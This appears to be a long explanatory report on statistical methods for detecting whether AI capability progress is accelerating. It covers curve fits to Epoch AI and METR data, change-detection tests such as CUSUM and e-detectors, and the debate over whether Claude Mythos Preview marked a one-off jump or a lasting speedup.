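A flexible curve can always match past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, starting with at least four or five, and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results for later models. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. It had chosen in advance to judge the curves by their errors over the next six months, but it also recorded errors for the next model and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

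The reasoning split did best on the three measures that sped up. On these, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

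No single curve clearly ranked first. To test how stable each ranking was, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, and compared the curves again. A curve counted among the best if it outranked the overall top curve in at least 5% of these trials, and several accelerating curves did. Epoch AI therefore concluded that progress had sped up but did not settle on a precise growth rate.

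Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after those models had done well, which also gave the split an advantage that testing on later data does not remove. Nobody fitting a curve in early 2024 would have known to separate them. The "reasoning" label covers several changes that happened within a few months, including more computing power at the time of use and more reinforcement learning. The split is good evidence that the pace changed in 2024, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible.

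### Where the window starts

METR's time horizons show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the first model an analyst includes. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years. The last column shows the yearly growth implied by the version 1.1 figures.

| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
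| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR describes the top row as a doubling about every seven months. The LessWrong estimate of three and a half months uses only models released in 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. After a year of growth, that would be about 19 hours at the slowest rate and more than 90 at the fastest.

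Some of the difference comes from a lull in 2023. On the version 1.1 tasks, the March GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November GPT-4 had one of 3.6 minutes. A line ending at Opus 4.5 therefore gives a doubling time of 151 days if it starts at the March model, but 116 days if it starts at the November model. Later windows also contain fewer models, and even the 131-day estimate has an interval from 107 to 161 days.

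The time-horizon scale may also make steady progress look like a change of pace. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time people need, instead of assuming a steady relationship. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would move quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down.

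The leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a time horizon of an hour in February 2025. Analysts see the growth of time horizons speed up at roughly the same time, so the scale may have exaggerated the change. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the Epoch index also sped up and does not use human times.

### Why different curves fit the same history

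Shorter doubling times in later windows could come from a sudden break or from a smooth upward bend. Suppose an index starts at 0, reaches 12 after one year and reaches 30 after two. Four of the shapes that Epoch AI tried can pass exactly through those points:

| Years since the start | Two joined lines | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
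| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | 48 | 54 | 57 | 60 |
| 4 | 66 | 84 | 98 | 120 |
| 5 | 84 | 120 | 158 | 300 |

Over the first two years, the curves differ by little more than a point at most, and real models fall about 1.2 points from Epoch AI's trend line. Six months later, the three smooth curves are still within 2 points of one another. A six-month test can therefore reject a bad curve but can't easily rank several good ones. Five years from the start, the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in year six.

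The hyperbola can be useful even though it reaches an infinite value. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that it could fit very closely until capability approaches some upper limit. If that limit is many orders of magnitude away, the curve might hold for a short time but over a huge range of capability. A good fit to past data is still weak evidence for the date of the singularity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, but that date has passed and the population is still finite.

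### The case for an S-curve

Progress could also slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve about as well as steady exponential growth. An S-curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

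Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for a short horizon and a long one. The S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which gives the most weight to a few recent models with long horizons, and the comparison used that same measure. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

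Later models have far exceeded this S-curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 to 109 minutes for leading models around June 2025, so the ceiling should be between three and four hours. METR published its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, along with its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

Ge and colleagues' other model, which multiplies an S-curve for the base model's abilities by another for reasoning, is harder to dismiss. It puts the inflection point for base abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves can look like exponential growth as long as a new curve takes over when the last one flattens. Under this model, continued exponential growth needs another advance as large as reasoning, and we can't tell from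 past scores whether one is coming.

METR objects to fitting S-curves before any slowdown is visible. The left half of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The most recent points, which influence the ceiling most, are also among the least certain. METR (2026) estimated in March that just capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

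The two-S-curve forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026, so the version 1.1 series, which ended in May, can't distinguish them. METR reported in November that exponential growth had continued, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but those results use a new set of tasks and don't simply extend the earlier series.

### Forecasts that would separate the curves

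The curves differ most clearly in their yearly gains. Two joined lines predict the same gain every year after the bend, 18 points in the example above. The quadratic's gains grow by a fixed amount each year, from 24 points in year three to 30 in year four and 36 in year five. With the exponential, each gain is 1.5 times the last. The hyperbola's gains grow by a larger factor every year, from 30 points to 60 and then 180. An S-curve's gains shrink after its inflection point.

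An analyst could publish the forecasts of all five for the next one and two years, with error ranges, and score them when the results arrive. The test would need to run for at least a year, on a measure that still has enough difficult tasks to show the gains.

Even then, a slight acceleration may go unnoticed. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady progress from accelerating progress, with a 5% chance of error either way. They assume ideal conditions, in which the observer sees every improvement and knows both the old rate and the exact acceleration to look for. The observer needs about 25 improvements if each one raises the arrival rate of the next by 5%, and about 70 if each raises it by 1%. Epoch AI's series has 13 record scores, which would be enough only if each raised the rate by about 15%, so that the last arrived at roughly five times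 the initial rate.

An observer who also has to estimate the old rate may need about 1.6 times as many observations as one who already knows it, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. They prove that no fixed number of observations is enough if the acceleration could be arbitrarily small. A report that finds no acceleration should therefore state the smallest acceleration detectable in its data.

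## Detecting a change while it is happening

The tests for past data give one answer about a finished series. Someone watching for a takeoff gets a new score every few weeks and wants an updated answer each time. Rerunning the same test after every release produces false alarms.

### Why repeating a test raises false alarms

Suppose Marlow's progress is steady, and after every release an analyst tests whether its scores have drifted from the old trend. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five releases, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that an analyst who keeps testing long enough is certain to find a break that never happened.

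This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of *n* errors usually lies within about √*n* of zero, so an ordinary test raises an alarm when the sum passes 1.96 × √*n*. But the largest swings in the sum grow like √(2*n* ln ln *n*), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √*n*.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used simulated AI scores to measure how often a repeated search for acceleration goes wrong. They fitted two lines to the scores, let a computer choose where the second began, and counted an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a set cut-off. With moderate noise, the method found a doubling of pace within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration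 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed it, fewer than a quarter of the accelerations it reported would be real.

Detection speed depended far more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising noise from half to four times its usual level made detection take about four times as long, while the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend their method only for flagging cases that need a closer look, and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

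A sequential test for change checks the data as each observation arrives. Statisticians judge such a test by its average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes, and its detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm. A stricter test lengthens both, so an observer has to decide how many more false alarms to accept in order to get a warning a month earlier.

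### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954, and factories still use it to monitor production. It adds up small deviations that would mean little one by one. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) gives the version for upward changes:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − μ₀) − *k*), starting from *C*₀ = 0

Here *x*ₙ is the new observation and μ₀ is its expected value if nothing has changed. The allowance, *k*, pulls the sum back towards zero so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. If the sum would fall below zero, it restarts at zero so that a run of low scores doesn't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit, *h*. Analysts usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect quickly.

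Suppose Marlow's baseline is 14 points a year, it releases a model every quarter, and its models typically score 3 points above or below the trend line. Its slope then doubles to 28 points a year. The analyst fixed the old trend line beforehand and uses an allowance of 1.5 points (half the typical scatter) and a limit of 15 points (five times the scatter).

| Months after the change | Gain on the old trend | Actual gain | Excess | Sum |
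|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 21 | 10.5 | 16.5 |

In this example, every model lands exactly on the new line, and the alarm sounds at nine months. With random errors of 3 points, the chance that the alarm has sounded is about 4% by six months, 65% by nine and 99% by twelve.

Lowering the limit from 15 to 7 would bring the alarm in the noise-free case forward to six months. But if the trend never changed, the average wait for a false alarm would drop from more than 900 releases to fewer than 60, or from over 200 years to about 14 at four releases a year.

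Those waits are correct only if the baseline is exactly right. If Marlow's true pace had been 16 points a year, the gap between its scores and the frozen line would grow by half a point every quarter. Even without noise, the sum would pass 15 at the eleventh release, and the analyst would mistake an error in the baseline for an acceleration. Any error of this kind will eventually set off the alarm, so the analyst needs to set an end date for the test as well as a limit.

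### A trial on the public scores

To run the same chart on real data, suppose an observer had frozen the trend in Epoch AI's series of record scores after GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. The line through the seven records up to then rises by 12.7 points a year, with a scatter of about 1.3 points. That scatter gives an allowance of 0.65 and a limit of 6.5.

| Record | Date | Excess over the frozen line | Sum |
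|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

By June 2026 the sum was close to the limit but had not reached it. This is a reason to keep watching, because the line was fitted to seven records and its extrapolation to June was uncertain by about 1.7 points, which could account for much of the excess. October was also chosen in hindsight.

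The table also uses the September 2026 edition of the index, which nobody had at the time. In an edition from late 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points instead of 153.06, a difference about 70% as large as the scatter.

### Monitoring against a fixed history

Page's chart will give a false alarm sooner or later even with a perfect baseline. Chu and colleagues proposed monitoring tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. An analyst first fits a trend to *m* past observations from a period known to be stable. As each new observation arrives, the analyst divides its forecast error by the usual size of the errors and adds it to a running total. One suitable boundary for the total after *n* new observations is

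√((*m* + *n*) × [*a*² + ln((*m* + *n*)/*m*)]), with *a*² = 2 ln(1/α).

For a 5% chance of a false alarm, α is 0.05 and *a*² is about 6. The logarithm makes the boundary rise faster than the largest swings in a sum of random errors, so most steady series never cross it.

If Marlow's analyst has 13 past scores, the boundary is 10.0 after three new releases and 10.3 after four. The excesses in the example, in units of the 3-point scatter, add up to 7.0 after three releases and 11.7 after four, so the alarm comes at twelve months instead of nine. Because the boundary keeps rising, a late change takes longer to detect. If the slope doubled only after 20 uneventful releases, the alarm would come after five further releases instead of four.

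The guarantee is approximate for a history as short as 13 scores and becomes exact only as the history grows. Chu and colleagues also found in simulations that the time to detection depends on the size of the change.

### A running probability of change

A different approach gives the observer a probability after each release instead of a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, *r*, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step, a run either grows by one or ends:

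- run continues: P(*r* + 1, data) = P(*r*, old data) × π × (1 − *H*)
- run ends: P(0, data) = the sum over all *r* of P(*r*, old data) × π × *H*

The predictive probability, π, is the probability of the new observation given a run of length *r*. The hazard, *H*, is the chance that a change occurs at any given step. After each observation, the computer divides each result by the total of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

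Suppose Marlow's analyst expects a change once in 20 releases, so *H* is 0.05. The analyst doesn't know how far scores would move after a change, and represents this uncertainty with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. For excesses of 3.5, 7 and 10.5, the probability that the pace has changed is 3% after the first release, 30% after the second and 99% after the third. An analyst who expected a change only once in 100 releases would get about 8% after the second release and 93% after the third, so the prior assumption matters a lot at six months but much less at nine.

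Readers can see this dependence and argue about it, which is an advantage over a limit chosen by convention. But the method has no built-in guarantee about false alarms, and Adams and MacKay tested it on much longer series, including 4,050 measurements from a borehole, three years of daily stock returns, and 111 years of weekly data on coal-mining disasters. Their basic model also treats observations within a run as scattered around a constant level. An AI index keeps rising, so the analyst must use deviations from the trend as the input or choose a model in which each run has its own slope.

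### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a guarantee about false alarms that holds for short series and doesn't require an exact model of the old data. The method resembles betting. At every release, the observer places a new imaginary bet of 1 unit that progress has sped up, and leaves the earlier bets running. The odds are set so that nobody could expect to profit if the old trend continued. After *n* releases without a change, the observer has staked *n* units and can expect to hold at most *n*. If the observer declares a change only when the bets are worth at least 100 units in total, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 100 releases.

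The total is easy to update:

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from *M*₀ = 0

Here *L*ₙ is the factor by which the new score multiplies each bet. For errors of 3 points and a target shift of 3 points, *L* = e^(*x*/3 − 0.5), where *x* is the excess over the old line. Excesses of 3.5, 7 and 10.5 multiply the bets by 1.9, 6.3 and 20, so the total is 1.9, then 18, then 390. With a limit of 100, the alarm comes at nine months.

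The analyst can treat the old trend as a range instead of a single number, and test the claim that Marlow's pace was at most 16 points a year. This allows for error in the estimate of 14. The excesses shrink to 3, 6 and 9, and the total reaches 157 at the third release, so the margin doesn't delay detection in this example.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose winning margins didn't follow any standard distribution. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and that the team's average had been −1 or worse. With a limit of 1,000, the method detected an improvement in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. That season provided dozens of games, whereas an AI lab might supply four results in a year.

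The guarantee holds only if, under the old trend, each release's expected score given the earlier releases is no higher than the line. A one-off jump breaks this condition because it raises every later score, and it would set off the alarm as well as Page's chart.

### Tests for explosive growth

Economists also have tests for a series that has started to feed on itself, as prices do in a financial bubble. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, describe them as warning alerts for central banks. The underlying regression is

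change in *y* = *a* + β × (previous value of *y*) + error.

β measures how the size of the next change depends on the current level, and if it is above zero, every rise makes the next one larger. At each new date, the analyst runs the regression on many windows of data that end on that date but start at different times, and keeps the strongest evidence that β is positive. Searching so many windows increases the risk of a false alarm, so *Econometric analysis of asset price bubbles* adjusts the critical values.

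For a takeoff, this test comes closer to checking whether a speed-up feeds itself than whether progress is faster. If Marlow goes from 14 points a year to a steady 28, growth isn't explosive, because each year's gain is the same as the last. The test counts even steady doubling as explosive, so an analyst would have to use the logarithm of a time horizon. The regressions also need many evenly spaced observations, so they would suit weekly counts of agents' work inside a lab better than a dozen model scores.

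### Which methods suit a few uneven releases

| Method | Result in the Marlow example | False alarms if nothing changes | Use with a few releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page's CUSUM | Alarm at 9 months | Over 900 releases apart on average, if the baseline is exact | Good, with an end date |
| Monitoring test | Alarm at 12 months | At most about 5% in total | Fair; needs a longer history |
| Bayesian online method | 30% at 6 months, 99% at 9 | No guarantee | Good, if the analyst publishes several priors |
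| E-detector | Alarm at 9 months | At least 100 releases apart on average | Best when the baseline is uncertain |
| Explosive-growth test | None; the growth isn't explosive | Depends on the adjustment for repeated tests | Poor |

An e-detector is the safest default for a capability index. A CUSUM is easier to explain and can run alongside it, but running both produces more false alarms, so the observer should say beforehand which one's alarm will count.

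Releases also come at irregular intervals. In Epoch AI's series since September 2024, the gap between records has ranged from 16 days to 104. Comparing each score with the line's value on the release date, as in the trial above, accounts for the uneven spacing. But three models released within a month count as three observations while providing almost no information about a slope, and they probably share training methods and errors. A long gap is also informative, because the record falls behind the line as the gap lengthens. Taking the best available score on a fixed day each quarter solves both problems but adds a few weeks' delay.

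### How large a change a year of releases can show

All of these methods use the same few scores, which limits how precisely they can estimate a slope. The standard error of a slope is the scatter divided by √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²), where *t* is each release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. For five quarterly releases over one year, the dates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their squared distances from the average add up to 0.625, so a scatter of 3 points gives a standard error of about 3.8 points a year. With the same scatter, three quarterly releases over half a year give a standard error of about 8.5 points a year.

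A doubling from 14 to 28 is 3.7 times the one-year error, so it would be easy to see. A 1.3-fold rise, to 18.2, is only 1.1 times that error and could easily be chance. Over half a year, even the doubling is only 1.6 times the error. The table gives the chance that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect each change.

| Releases | Error in the slope | 1.3-fold rise | 1.5-fold rise | Doubling |
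|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three over half a year | 8.5 | 13% | 21% | 50% |
| Five over one year | 3.8 | 30% | 58% | 98% |
| Nine over two years | 1.5 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

An observer who reports "no sign of acceleration" after six months has therefore used a test that would miss a real doubling half the time. If a lab sped up by 30%, the evidence would probably remain inconclusive for more than a year.

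These odds assume the baseline and scatter are known. They would be worse if the analyst had to estimate the scatter from three new scores. They would be much better if scores stayed as close to the trend as in Epoch AI's series, where the scatter is about 1.2 points. The error over half a year would then be about 3.4 points a year, and a doubling would be clear. Reducing measurement noise, for example by running each model on more benchmarks, can allow a verdict months earlier under the same decision rule.

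### How economists detect recessions

Economists have dealt publicly with the same trade-off for decades. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed March 2001 as the latest peak in the economy. The economy had peaked again in December 2007, beginning a new recession, but the committee did not announce this until 1 December 2008, almost a year later.

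NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) shows why the evidence took so long to become clear. Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and then fell every month, but gross domestic product rose in the first two quarters of 2008, and sales by manufacturers and traders didn't peak until June. A measure of national income that should in theory equal gross domestic product had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. Waiting for revised data adds to the delay, and Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) says an announcement can come a year or more after the event.

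A recession is sometimes over by the time the committee announces that it has begun. According to *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list on committee member Jeffrey Frankel's website, the committee announced the start of the 2001 recession on 26 November 2001. In July 2003, it announced that the recession had ended in November 2001. It took 15 months to announce that the next recession had ended in June 2009. These announcements are useful to historians but come too late for anyone deciding whether to act.

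The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster signal. CBS News' *Is the U.S. headed for a recession?* explains that the Sahm rule triggers when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low over the previous 12 months. If the low was 3.6%, the rule triggers when the average reaches 4.1%. Anyone can check it on the day the jobs figures come out. Averaging over three months filters out some noise, much as the allowance does in a CUSUM.

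The rule triggered on 2 August 2024, when the July figures showed unemployment at 4.3%. Daniel's *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024) reported that Sahm wasn't concerned the country was in a recession at that moment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* noted that the economy had grown at rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of that year. It added that no theory requires the half-point cut-off to signal a recession, and that the rule rests on few past cases.

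A rule strict enough to avoid all false alarms can fail to warn of a real risk. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* argues that some risk of recession remains even when no rule has triggered. Such rules can help a government respond to a recession, but they are less useful for preventing one.

Sahm could check her cut-off against past recessions, but there are no agreed past takeoffs, so an observer can estimate a takeoff alarm's error rates only from simulations and periods of ordinary progress. That is a good reason to copy both halves of the American system. A fast public rule, such as an e-detector with a published limit, could trigger minor, easily reversed steps, such as asking labs for the scores of their internal models. A panel could then take longer to confirm and date the change. If the panel uses a CUSUM, a natural first estimate of the date is the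 last release at which the sum was zero. In the Marlow example, this gives the correct date, nine months before the alarm.

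## Telling a lasting trend from a jump at one release

An alarm shows that scores have left the old line, but not whether they will keep moving away from it. Suppose Marlow's scores have risen by 14 points a year, and its newest model lands 6 points above the line. If this is a level shift, later models will also score about 6 points above the old line. If the slope has doubled, the gap will grow by 3.5 points every quarter. Nobody can tell which on release day, because a single score can't determine both a level and a slope. Both changes can also happen at once, as in Epoch AI's fits for reasoning models.

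### Why one model can stand out

A lab can train one model with far more computing power than its past growth would imply. Todd describes this as bringing future capabilities into the present, since the lab can't keep increasing its computing power at that rate. Outsiders can look for hints of such a jump in the model's price. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, published by The Decoder, reports that Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per word as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 5.7% higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks.

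A lab that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but only until it catches up. Release timing can also mislead. If Marlow skips a release, two ordinary steps will look like one large step when its next model comes out.

Using more computing power when a model runs can also raise its score. Anthropic rates each model by its best result across all effort settings, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 came with a new "extra high" setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 76.7% on a coding benchmark at low effort and 89.8% at high effort, though the two most expensive settings scored slightly lower than high effort.

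Labs may also train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models for similar tasks, according to comments Anthropic published.

Finally, a record may be partly luck. If five models are equally able and each score has an error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 3.5 points too high. Scoring that model again on more benchmarks then tends to lower its score. Something similar may explain why two Claude models' scores fell on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Between June and September 2026, Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5 as the number of benchmarks behind its score rose from 67 to 97. Opus 5 fell from 162.1 in July to 160.7 in September. Both changes were well within the error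 bars.

| Cause | Next two or three releases | Check available sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large training run | Models of ordinary size stay on the old line; large ones gain less than usual until the line catches up | Price, speed, estimates of training compute |
| Laggard catching up | Fast gains until the lab reaches the leader, then the leader's pace | Whether the industry's best score is on trend |
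| Long gap before release | Ordinary gains for the time that has passed | Dates on which training finished |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores stay high on old tests but not on new ones | Private tests and real work |
| More computing at the time of use | Ordinary gains once spending levels off | Scores at equal cost |
| Chance | Scores fall back towards the old line, with few new records | A second scoring on more benchmarks |
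| Faster underlying pace | Each record stands further above the old line | None; it takes later models |

### What a jump does to a CUSUM

The CUSUM chart in the previous section summed each model's distance from the old line, minus an allowance of 1.5 points, and raised an alarm when the sum passed 15. After a one-off jump of 6 points, each release adds 4.5 to the sum, so the chart raises an alarm at the fourth release even though progress has continued at the old rate since the jump.

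The remedy is to chart each quarter's gain instead of the level. Marlow usually gains 3.5 points a quarter, and a doubled slope would add another 3.5. The allowance is half of that extra gain, or 1.75, and a suitable limit in this example is 5.

| Releases since the change | Jump, charted as levels | Jump, charted as gains | Doubled slope, charted as gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
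| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Limit | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The jump affects only one gain, so its effect fades. The doubled slope raises every gain and triggers the alarm at nine months, the same delay as before. A jump of more than 6.75 points would still trigger this alarm immediately, so the limit has to allow for the largest jump the observer is willing to ignore.

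Noise is a much bigger problem for gains than for levels, because each gain is the difference between two scores. If scores have an error of 3 points, gains have an error of about 4.2. A score that is 3 points too high makes one gain 3 points too large and the next 3 points too small. With a limit of 5 and quarterly releases, Marlow's analyst would get a false alarm roughly every three or four years. Raising the limit to 12 would make false alarms about as rare as on the chart of levels, but a doubled slope would then take seven releases, or 21 months, to trigger an alarm.

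The remedy works well only when scores are precise. With a scatter of 1.2 points, as in Epoch AI's series, a limit of 5 would give fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 releases. When scores are noisier, an observer can use the chart of levels to raise the alarm, then wait for more models before deciding whether the change was a lasting trend or a jump at one release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the system card, its published report on tests of the model, Anthropic applied the two-line method of Ho and colleagues to the AECI scores of its own record-setting models. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break.

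Anthropic described the same jump more usefully in the system card for Opus 4.7. A line through Anthropic's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

A level shift of that size would produce slope ratios like Anthropic's without any change in the underlying pace. Suppose the second line starts at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 was exactly on the first line. The first line rises 2.3 points in two months, and a jump of 5.8 makes the total gain 8.1, for a ratio of about 3.6. If the second line starts at Opus 4.5 instead, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the ratio falls to about 2.1 because the same jump is spread over a longer period.

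Anthropic warned that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely, and that choosing different benchmarks could have changed the result. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each past release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It said it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

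The newsletter post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explored what would follow if the jump at Mythos Preview's release marked a lasting speedup. It started from a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and estimated the jump at 2.86 doublings, which gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. It then assumed that progress had become three times as fast, so the horizon would double every month instead of every three. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring it to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. When the author put a one-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the model predicted an AI able to do all AI research by about February 2027.

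If the three-month doubling time had resumed from 87 hours, the horizon would have reached about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks, after seven months. The forecast was 25 times as large because it treated one score as a change in slope rather than a one-time jump. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier and didn't consider monthly doubling likely.

Todd considered four explanations:

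- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up.
- Anthropic had used unusually large amounts of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.
- The model had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that would make progress on long tasks keep accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

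He found the first two most plausible but didn't rule out the others. One test he proposed was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. That test can rule out a fluke, but it can't distinguish a jump from an acceleration, because both leave later models above the old line. A better test would have been whether the distance from the line was growing.

### Why Opus 4.7 settled so little

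Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the usual variation. Some readers concluded that the acceleration was over. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took the result as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its extra size.

Opus 4.7 wasn't a frontier model, since Mythos Preview had already scored higher. It therefore couldn't affect the slope ratio, which Anthropic calculates from record-setting models alone. A lab's second-best model can stay on the old line while its best models rise above it. The old line passed through models that had been Anthropic's best when they came out, so a second-best model would normally fall below it. Opus 4.7 scored slightly above the line, which was a stronger result than it looked.

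Nine days was also too little time for Mythos Preview to contribute much to another model, even allowing for earlier use inside the company. The two models differed in purpose as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building working cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that Anthropic had deliberately scaled back the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7. A difference between their scores therefore doesn't by itself show that the pace of research changed.

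Opus 4.7 provided some evidence about what caused the jump. If a new method had immediately improved everything Anthropic trained, Opus 4.7 should have been further above the trend line. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes as less capable than its best model, landed on the old trend in May. Both results fit the idea that the jump came from a larger class of model, but they couldn't show how fast that class would improve.

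### Later models

Claude Mythos 5, the next model to set a record, came out in June. In that month's edition of the AECI, Anthropic scored it at 161.3 and Mythos Preview at 158.9, a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks. The old slope predicts a gain of 2.3 points over that time, and a doubled slope predicts 4.7. Anthropic concluded that the trend had only shifted upwards and that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

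The best estimate fits that reading, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5 alone spanned 8 points, more than three times the difference between the two predictions. The result was more useful as evidence against a fluke, because a second large model was also well above the old line.

Opus 5 followed in July. It was statistically level with Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was the first Opus model to score above the trend. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". Opus 5's score weakened the explanation based on size, because a cheaper model had matched the large one. According to The Decoder, an average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $2.03 with Opus 5 and $2.75 with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. But price is only a rough guide to size, and labs can use a large model to help train a smaller one.

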